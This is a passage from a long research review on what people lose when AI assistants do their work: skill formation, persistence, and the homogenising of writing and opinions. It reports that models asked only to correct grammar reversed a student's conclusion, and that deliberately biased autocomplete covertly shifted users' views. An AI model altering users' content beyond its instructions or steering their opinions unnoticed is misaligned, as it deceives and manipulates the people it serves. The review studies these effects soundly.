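Someone who sends an apology written by an assistant may still have to face the recipient without having worked out what they are sorry for. Several experiments have tested what people miss when an assistant does their thinking, though with fractions, computer code and essays instead of apologies. In most of them, some people do a task with an assistant and others do it alone, and then everyone works without help.

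### Ten minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with 1,222 people in the United States. It consists of three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems online:

1. Chance decided whether each person would practise with an assistant or alone.
2. Everyone did 12 practice problems. People in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could use it however they liked. Anyone who gave a wrong answer, in either group, saw the correct solution.
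3. The sidebar disappeared without warning. The instructions had said that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.
4. Everyone did the same three test problems without help.

The researchers gave the assistant each practice problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. GPT-5 can do fractions without this help, but this setup removed the risk of a wrong answer and the need to type out the problem.

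While they had the assistant, people in the AI group solved more problems than those working alone, but on the test they solved fewer (57% compared with 73%).

Much of that gap may come from how the researchers decided whose results to count. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass this check by copying the AI's answers. After this rule and an attention check, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 122 of the 163 who had worked alone. Those excluded from the group that worked alone were presumably its weakest members.

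Because the groups were random, about a quarter of the AI group should have been just as weak. If those people had solved none of the test problems, and everyone else in the AI group had done as well as the people who had worked alone, the AI group's average would have been about 56%, almost exactly its actual average. This is the worst case, but it means that the flaw could have produced the whole gap even if using AI had no effect.

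Liu and colleagues point out this problem and fixed it in a repeat experiment with 667 new people. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the other. People who worked without AI also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant.

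The gap shrank, but the AI group still solved fewer of the test problems than the others did (71% against 77%). The difference was 0.19 standard deviations, which would rarely arise by chance. On a test of three problems, that is one extra mistake for every five or six people.

The paper describes this as AI impairing people's performance, but the comparison doesn't show whether their skills got worse or only failed to improve. The people who worked alone had just practised 11 problems, one of which came up again in the test, and people get better at fractions with practice. Anyone who copied the answers missed most of that practice. To show that using the assistant made people worse at fractions, the experiment would have needed another group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated.

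### Giving up

Each problem also had a "skip" button. Wrong answers had no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try and use it to measure persistence.

In the flawed experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems and the other group skipped 11%, though some of those skips may have come from people who couldn't do fractions. In the repeat, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the assistant had no effect on persistence, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The repeat, which was the better of the two fraction experiments, therefore gives little support to the claim about persistence in the paper's title.

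A third experiment, on reading, provides stronger support. In total, 201 people answered questions of the kind used in American college entrance tests. They read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video-game tournaments are a sport, and chose how the author of one would reply to the other. After a trial question, one group answered five questions with GPT-5 and the other answered five without it. Both groups then answered three more without AI. The group that had used AI got 76% of these final questions right, compared with 89% for the other group. It also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because that is too little time to read the texts. Both differences were significant.

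Missed practice is a weaker explanation here, since five questions can hardly teach an adult to read more carefully. It seems more likely that some people stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which the experiments measured. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. People who don't struggle with a problem may also never learn that they could have solved it.

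A simpler explanation may be that participants knew they would be paid the same however many answers they got right. Someone who has been getting answers without effort may then see no reason to start reading when the assistant is taken away. That reluctance is real, but it might disappear if they had a reason to care about the answer, such as an exam or a colleague waiting for an apology. The test also came straight after the practice, so the study can't show whether anyone was still giving up more easily the next day.

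### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the repeated fractions experiment, about 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Test results differed a good deal between these three groups.

| How people practised | People | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, mostly asking for answers | 189 | 65% |
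| With AI, mostly asking for hints | 82 | 76% |
| With AI available but unused | 37 | 89% |
| Alone, with no AI available | 277 | 77% |

The loss was almost entirely among the people who asked for answers. They also skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints and 7% for those who had worked alone. These differences do not establish that asking for hints protects people, or that an assistant that gave hints by default would do no harm.

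The experiment doesn't establish that, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and the table shows how much such choices can matter. The 37 people who ignored the assistant and the 277 who never had one practised in much the same way, without AI, yet those who ignored it solved 12 percentage points more of the test. The unused assistant is unlikely to have caused this difference. People who turn down available answers are probably better at fractions, or keener, than average. Similar differences between people could also explain the 11-point gap between asking for hints and asking for answers.

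Liu and colleagues looked for such differences and found no significant ones in the three easy problems at the start. But those problems could only show who couldn't add fractions, not who would lose patience with a three-step problem. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not necessarily causal". Settling the matter takes an experiment in which the researchers decide who gets answers and who gets hints, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two versions of a maths assistant.

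The 61% is also evidence of what people do when an assistant gives answers to anyone who asks. It is probably higher than it would be among people who want to learn something, because the instructions in this experiment invited participants to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions" and nothing depended on their learning. Even so, more than a quarter asked mainly for hints.

### Learning a new programming tool

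In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to paid work than fractions, which most adults rarely need after school. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and had them learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone could search the web.

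The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations). They were also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for the AI group. Some of those errors could only be fixed by understanding how Trio works. If this explanation is right, people who used the assistant missed the part of the task they would have learned the most from.

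From screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns in how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four others also handed work over, by repeatedly asking the assistant to fix or check their code, but they took longest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24%.

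Two people had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood what it had written. They scored 86%. Retyping the assistant's code by hand made no notable difference compared with pasting it. The groups were tiny and people had again sorted themselves into them, so the scores are closer to case histories than to measurements. They suggest that what matters is whether a person thinks about the solution at some point, even after the assistant has supplied it. A user who receives a finished apology could still ask why it concedes one point and not another.

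Shen and Tamkin gave participants little reason to think about learning Trio, since they told them to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone $150. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one reported feeling "lazy". An employee who expected to use Trio for the next year might have behaved differently.

In an early trial for this study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment service and checked the screen recordings. When researchers in this field merely ask people not to use AI, they can't be sure they are comparing people who used it with people who didn't.

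### A test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days before testing for an effect, since one that lasts a term would matter much more than one that lasts an hour. He randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation over two weeks on a topic in artificial intelligence, either with ChatGPT or without any AI. In the new year he invited them back without saying why and gave them a multiple-choice test.

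The students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD. The ChatGPT users also reported spending less time on the work, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so by his estimate a large part of the loss came from studying less.

That split is uncertain because the students reported their own hours, and the test statistic for the difference in hours doesn't match the averages and spreads printed beside it. The statistic for the main result does match.

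Another weakness is that nobody tested the students straight after their presentations. The paper's graph of forgetting starts both groups at 100%, but this is an assumption. The ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. The test also covered all the topics evenly, although each student had prepared only one, and it is unclear how much of it covered what they had studied. Finally, 35 of the 120 students didn't come back for the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but those who left the ChatGPT group may have differed from those who left the other group.

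Barcaui didn't check whether the students told to avoid AI avoided it. If some secretly used it, as people did in Shen and Tamkin's trials, and AI does reduce retention, the true gap would be larger than the one he found.

### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of outsourcing and one of the weakest. The researchers had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine, and one had no tools. Everyone wore an electrode cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity, which the researchers used to estimate how strongly different regions were working together.

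These connections were strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes later. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions. The former ChatGPT users now wrote unaided, but their connections were still weaker than those of people who had written unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt", and many readers took it as proof that chatbots damage the brain.

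Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study shows "no stupidity, no brain on vacation", and that stronger brain connections aren't necessarily better. They can mean that someone is absorbed in a task or struggling with it. The neuroscientist Adam Green told the magazine that people in the fourth session were also rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may draw on the brain differently. When people who had been writing alone switched to ChatGPT, their connections grew stronger, the opposite of what we would expect if using ChatGPT simply made the brain less active.

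In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to be reliable. They also note that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how it corrected for running so many. At the usual threshold, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant by chance.

The finding about quotations is easier to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that people who had used a search engine were as good at quoting their essays as people who had used no tool. If every tool weakened memory in proportion to the help it gave, the search group should have done somewhat worse. A simpler explanation is that people remember sentences they wrote and not sentences ChatGPT wrote for them. This is unsurprising and no sign of damage, but it means that if Sam brings up a line from the apology, the person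 who sent it may not recognise the line.

### An experiment in which AI helped

Students learned more with AI in an experiment that was at least as careful as any of these. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective US college, into supervised computer rooms. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and gave those students ChatGPT already open on the screen, with no special instructions for it to act as a tutor. All the students then took a short test, and returned about a week later to take a longer test and write another essay, all without help.

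In the March version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that access to AI raised scores on the immediate test by 0.25 SD. In the July version, which includes one more student, the increase is 0.27 SD. Students without AI got 56.3% right, and those with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. On a longer test a week later, the advantage was 5.1 points, which is also 0.27 SD because the scores were less spread out.

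Only 68% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If the others gained nothing from having it available, the effect on those who used it was larger, about 0.40 SD.

The revision changed the essay results more. In the March version, graders rated the essays written with AI as better. In the July version, the improvement in those essays was too small to distinguish from chance, but when the students wrote alone a week later, those who had used AI did better on two of the five qualities graded, clarity of style and relevance to the question.

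The study had only 211 students, so the true effect on the immediate test could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. About 5% of the students who had not been allowed AI broke the rules during that test, for example by looking things up, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among those who had been allowed it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a third of the gain. The cheating also looks like a small case of carry-over, since some students kept looking for help when it was forbidden after half an hour with an assistant. But they already had ChatGPT open in front of them, and that alone may have tempted them.

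The gain was also uneven. Students in the bottom quarter by college grades or entrance-test scores gained only about 0.05 SD, while most of those above them gained several times as much. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant could raise the average but leave the weakest students further behind.

A gain is also not unusual. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on learning with AI, which average 0.18 SD in AI's favour. Many of those experiments tested assistants set up to coach students, so the average is better evidence of what AI can do than of what it does by default.

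### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than their results. The table leaves out the flawed fractions experiment and the brain recordings. A minus sign means people did worse after working with AI.

| Task | People tested | Time allowed | Paid for correct answers? | Difference on the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction problems | 585 | Their own pace | No | −0.19 SD |
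| Reading questions | 168 | Their own pace | No | −0.42 SD |
| New programming tool | 52 | Up to 35 minutes, as fast as possible | No | −0.74 SD |
| Presentation on AI | 85 | Two weeks | No | −0.68 SD |
| Essay on a new subject | 211 | Up to 35 minutes, with nothing gained by finishing early | Yes | +0.27 SD |

Some of the spread is probably an artefact of small samples. Of the four experiments that found a loss, the two smallest found the largest losses. A small study can detect only a large effect, so any clear result it reports tends to be exaggerated. For example, the loss in Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, was 1.7 SD, but in their main study it was less than half that. The fractions figure comes from by far the largest group and is the least likely to be inflated.

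Differences in how students used their time may explain why the Middlebury experiment found a gain, though small numbers do not. Students there spent about 33 minutes on the work with or without AI, but those with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. This added only about a minute and a half of reading, which is unlikely to account for the whole gain, so the assistant's explanations probably taught them something as well. Barcaui's students, by contrast, could stop whenever they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped two and a half hours sooner than those without it.

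The effect on learning also depends on whether producing the answer is the skill being practised. People learn fractions by working them out, so if an assistant supplies the answer, they have only the answer to learn from. The Middlebury test asked about facts and ideas, which a student could pick up from an explanation or from an essay the assistant had drafted. Contractor and Reyes used the chat records to separate students who had AI do the work from those who used it to understand the subject. Those who had it do the work still learned some facts about gene editing, and scored above the students without AI on the immediate test. Their essays improved by 0.54 SD while they had the assistant, but showed no measurable improvement a week later, when they had to write for themselves.

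An apology is more like the fractions in this respect. The finished text is of some use to Sam, but writing it themselves would have given the writer a clearer view of what they did.

The experiments also gave people different reasons to make an effort. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes, and students were told to work as they would on a college assignment. Of the students allowed to use AI, 57% asked it to explain something, which was the most common use, and 31% had it draft text. In the fractions experiment, where accuracy earned nothing, most people asked for the answer. The students, tasks and models also differed, so the reward may not explain the difference in use. But it seems unlikely that people use an assistant the same way for every task.

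These conditions changed together from one study to the next, so nobody can yet say which matters most. An inexpensive first step would be to repeat the fractions experiment and pay half the participants for each test problem they solve. If payment closed the gap in skipping, the assistant would have affected people's willingness to do a dull task, which is less worrying than a loss of persistence. If a gap in solving remained among the paid participants, it would point to missed practice.

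Students working at home are more like Barcaui's students than those at Middlebury, because they can stop when the essay is finished, and many use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes note that their own result measures what students learn in a fixed amount of time, and that whether AI raises or lowers learning overall depends on what students do with the time they save.

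## Experiments on writing with an assistant: style, ideas and opinions

An assistant that does the work also changes what people hand in, and their wording, ideas and opinions can each become more alike. Suppose two people have each shouted at Sam and each ask an assistant for help with an apology email. Their emails might share wording, such as "I take full responsibility", or an idea, such as offering to buy Sam a coffee. The writers might also come away with the same opinion, such as that the meeting was badly run. Any one of these can happen without the others, but people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

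### Measuring how alike two texts are

Take three very short apologies: "Sorry I shouted", "Sorry I interrupted" and "Forgive me for yelling". A computer can turn each into a list of numbers by counting how often it contains each word. The usual way to compare two such lists, A and B, is cosine similarity:

A·B / (|A| × |B|).

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' length. "Sorry I shouted" and "Sorry I interrupted" share two of their three words, so they score 2/(√3 × √3), or 0.67. "Sorry I shouted" and "Forgive me for yelling" share no words and score 0, although they mean almost the same thing.

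Word counts therefore capture wording but miss ideas. To get closer to ideas, researchers use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers apply the same formula to the embeddings and average the scores over many pairs of texts. A score of 0.5 means little by itself, since requests for leave resemble one another more than short stories do, so only a difference between groups doing the same task is informative. Even then, a higher score doesn't show whether topic, tone or phrasing converged, because an embedding mixes all three.

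### Better stories, less variety

The best-known early result comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Participants wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or with the option of a few three-sentence ideas from an AI. Readers then rated the stories, and the final data contain 3,519 ratings of 293 stories.

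Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone did. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. The AI supplied only starting ideas, so shared ideas probably explain more of the similarity than shared phrasing does.

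The loss of variety is starker in brainstorming. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a task in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those using ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People without ChatGPT all had different ideas. This is the most striking case in the research, but variety fell by a statistically significant amount in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments.

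An analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant reduction in the diversity of ideas under real-world conditions, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

Whether any of this is a loss depends on who reads the results. Sam gets only one apology and has no reason to care that it resembles a stranger's. But similarity matters to a publisher choosing between three hundred stories, and to a company that asks nine employees for ideas and gets the same castle from all of them.

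### Indian and American writers

People who start furthest from a shared default may move furthest towards it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Participants wrote four short pieces in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

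The researchers gave GPT-4o no instruction about culture, so they were testing its default behaviour. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It adapted once the writer had typed something recognisably Indian.

With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group had moved further towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. The Indian writers moved further, as the researchers had expected. Using the AI brought their texts 0.22 SD closer to unassisted American writing, while it brought American texts only 0.12 SD closer to unassisted Indian writing.

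The Indian participants also used the assistant more. Suggestions supplied about 53% of an average Indian text and 42% of an American one, so some of the difference between the groups may come from how much people accepted rather than what the model offered. Both groups ignored most suggestions. People accepted only 12% of the 12,015 that appeared, but these supplied roughly half of what they wrote.

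These results are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Its main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, but the texts come from only 118 people and each appears in dozens of pairs, so one unusual writer can shift many scores.

A different method, applied to the same texts, gave a similar result. The researchers trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 91% of the time for unassisted writing and 84% for assisted writing. On the leave emails alone, which mention no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

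People with suggestions chose much the same topics as those who wrote alone. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who had suggestions, although sushi appeared in three of the assisted essays and none of the others. The descriptions changed more. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and honouring cows. Another, with suggestions, mentioned the lights and sweets, then "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that could describe almost any festival.

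Indian writers also used a wider range of words with the AI, matching the range the Americans used. A piece of writing can therefore become more varied while the group's writing becomes more uniform, and a writer who looked only at their own work would see an improvement.

### Essays that change their answer

An assistant can also change what a text concludes. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*). Forty-five wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of those 55 had it write at least 40% of the text.

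A language model then sorted the essays into those arguing for, against or neither. Heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than those of people without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 in every 100 unassisted essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 heavily assisted ones would be. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with their essays as everyone else was with theirs.

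Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to rely on it. Those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let it write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The fair comparison is between all 55 people who had access and the 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays about as often as people without access, the increase in neutral essays across the whole group would be about a third, which a study this small could easily miss or produce by chance.

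Some evidence counts against that explanation. If undecided people had been more likely to become heavy users, the light users should have been unusually opinionated. But in the embedding analysis, the light users' essays looked much like those of people who wrote alone. This makes selection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the analysis covers an essay's content in general, not just which side it took.

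Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

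The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space that no student's essay had occupied. This happened even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed this, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and added that the country will be ready once it can introduce the cars efficiently.

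The models also removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns in general revisions, and 31% to 56% when told to make minimal edits. The students rarely changed their use of any part of speech by more than 5%. Removing pronouns makes an essay on traffic policy more formal, but it could also change "I shouted at you" in an apology to "the tone of the meeting was regrettable".

No writer was present to reject these edits, so the test doesn't show which ones people would keep. Most people would probably notice if an edit reversed their conclusion, but they might not notice if it removed a "perhaps".

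### Thirty days without ChatGPT

All these effects could disappear as soon as people write alone again. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a lasting effect in 61 students. They randomly assigned 31 of them to use ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, while the other 30 did the same tasks unaided. Everyone worked without ChatGPT the day before this period, the day after it, and in a follow-up survey 30 days later.

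In one kind of task, students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. The table gives the average similarity between students' answers, measured with embeddings.

| When | ChatGPT group | Unaided group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Days 2–6, first group using ChatGPT | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Day 7, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.33 |
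| Day 30, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The ChatGPT group had produced more original and more useful ideas during the five days. Most of that advantage was gone on day 7, but some of the similarity remained. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the boost to creativity is temporary but the loss of variety lasts.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The day-30 result rests on one question, about uses for a sponge. The gap between the groups was twice as wide on day 30 as on day 7, although a lasting effect of five days' use ought to fade, or at least not grow. Nothing seems to have stopped the students from using ChatGPT in between. If those who had got used to it carried on, the wider gap might reflect a month of use.

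The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. According to the text, the ChatGPT group's answers were still more tightly clustered on day 7, but the table for the relevant task shows the same spread for both groups. The text also reports no difference in originality on day 30, while one table lists a significant advantage of 3.69 points for the ChatGPT group and the averages in another differ by 0.16. The similarity result could still be right despite these errors, but a repeat by another team would be more useful than any further analysis of these 61 students.

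A larger experiment gives the idea some support. PromptLayer's *Human creativity in the age of LLMs*, a software company's summary of the research, describes more than 1,100 people who did creative tasks with a standard assistant, with an AI coach that suggested strategies, or alone. Groups that had seen the AI's strategies kept producing more similar ideas after the researchers took the AI away. People can remember and reuse strategies, so this may be ordinary learning from a shared source, as when a class learns one brainstorming method from a textbook.

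### Autocomplete with an opinion

Opinions are harder to study, because people don't necessarily believe what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, therefore examined people's writing and surveyed their opinions separately. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue that it is, and others had one set up to argue that it isn't. The assistant's position affected both the posts, as 500 independent judges confirmed, and the opinions people gave in the survey afterwards.

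In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. As they typed, an autocomplete system that the researchers had instructed to favour one side suggested ways to continue. Someone who typed "The death penalty is" might have seen "wrong because courts make mistakes" appear in grey.

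In the survey that followed, people's answers had moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of its range. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the autocomplete changed opinions more than prepared arguments did. The researchers gave some participants these arguments to read to check whether exposure to good arguments alone explained the assistant's effect. Something about writing with the suggestions must have added to it.

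The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but both groups' opinions still shifted about as much as everyone else's. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this was a surprise because both methods can protect people against misinformation.

The researchers attribute this to participants having written the biased views themselves. Psychologists have long known that people who argue for a position tend to move towards it. This could also explain why warnings have so little effect. People can distrust an argument once they know who supplied it, but a sentence they have accepted and built a paragraph around feels like their own. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who seemed to discount the flattery they expected, were receiving advice from an AI rather than putting its words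 into their own essays.

But that can't be the whole explanation if Particle.news is right that opinions moved even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers another possibility. Its participants took only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A person might reject the suggested sentence about mistaken courts and still spend the next few minutes thinking about mistakes rather than deterrence. This mechanism is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect.

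People answered the survey without the assistant, so the opinions in their writing had carried over at least that far. But they answered it just after writing, so the half-point effect might have lasted for years or only a few hours.

### Do ordinary assistants lean the same way for everyone?

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, whereas ChatGPT has no instruction to oppose the death penalty in every essay. The results apply to a whole population only if ordinary assistants have leanings of their own and those leanings are the same for most users.

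*IssueBench* (2025) tests whether models show such leanings when people ask them for help with writing. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 request templates, for a total of 2,490,576 requests. The issues and templates came from real conversations with language models. The models had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues. The researchers also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all the models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

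So the condition seems to hold in part. Rival assistants share leanings as well as metaphors, so switching between them would do little to balance what a user reads. But *IssueBench* measures what models write, with no users involved, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. A lean that shows up across thousands of essays may also be far weaker than the lean of an assistant told to argue one side. *Reactive Writers* cautions that the persuasive effects it found may depend on the assistant being opinionated.

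An assistant may also shift essays towards neutrality rather than towards one side. Heavy users in the money-and-happiness experiment produced more neutral essays, while the models that edited the self-driving essays tended to make them more favourable to the cars. If people come to believe what they have written, the same assistant could make them less decided about one question and more enthusiastic about another.

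A rough calculation suggests that an assistant's flattery, or tendency to agree with each user, wouldn't cancel out a lean that assistants share. Suppose the shared lean moves everyone 0.1 points towards supporting a policy, and flattery moves each person 0.3 points further towards the side they already take. Supporters then move 0.4 points towards support, and opponents move 0.2 points away from it. If there are equal numbers of each, average support still rises by 0.1 points.

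The two would offset each other only if an assistant dropped its own lean once it knew the user's. No published study seems to have tested this in political writing. The models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side, but on decisions such as how to invest. Researchers could resend the *IssueBench* requests with a sentence added about the user's view, then have people write with the same unmodified assistants and survey those people a month later.

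Until then, the users most exposed to a shared lean are probably those who don't tell the assistant which side to take. Someone who asks for an essay about AI regulation, rather than one opposing it, gets whatever lean the model has and may not yet have an opinion to compare it with.

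## School and medical records: skills over months and years

In the experiments on outsourced work, people used an assistant for between ten minutes and two weeks. School and medical records cover much longer periods, and the work they record matters to the people doing it. But AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so researchers need other ways to separate its effects from those of other changes.

### Problems that students can paste into a chatbot

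American high-school students report cheating about as much as they did before ChatGPT, but records of how they study suggest a larger change. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year.

The study compared two kinds of problem. A student can copy a word problem, such as one about mixing two liquids, into a chatbot and paste the answer back within seconds. A graph problem is harder to hand over, because the student has to read a plot and work with it on the ALEKS page. A new curriculum or a weaker year group should affect the time students spend on both kinds, while copying answers from a chatbot should reduce only the time they spend on word problems.

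The table shows how time on word problems changed relative to time on graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Level | Change in relative time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 (ages 10–11) | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems held steady, so the change came from the word problems. In Grade 5 there was no detectable change.

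A minority of students could have produced the whole change in these averages, because the study averages the logarithm of time, which gives very fast answers a lot of influence. If one college answer in seven took a tenth of the usual time and the rest took as long as before, the average would fall by about 28%.

Rismanchian and colleagues also studied an ALEKS test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Relative time on word problems fell by 11.6% among students at home but didn't change among supervised students. This is good evidence that the extra speed came from outside help and not from better maths. However, these are different students from those in the table, so the result doesn't show directly what the students in the table would have done under supervision.

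To find out whether students were learning less, the researchers looked at 6,698 supervised answers to randomly selected test questions. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (odds ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.98). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 53%.

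The interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no change. Randomly shuffling the labels "word" and "graph" among the questions produced a change at least as large 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when the shuffling was only among questions of similar difficulty. The evidence for lost knowledge is therefore much weaker than the evidence for faster work.

On the unsupervised test, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why results improved without supervision but worsened with it. But the two changes could have separate causes: students at home may be using AI during the test, while supervised students may be doing worse for another reason, such as weaker reading, which would make word problems harder. The researchers didn't observe AI use, so they couldn't check whether the students who pasted in answers while studying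 were the ones who later got questions wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

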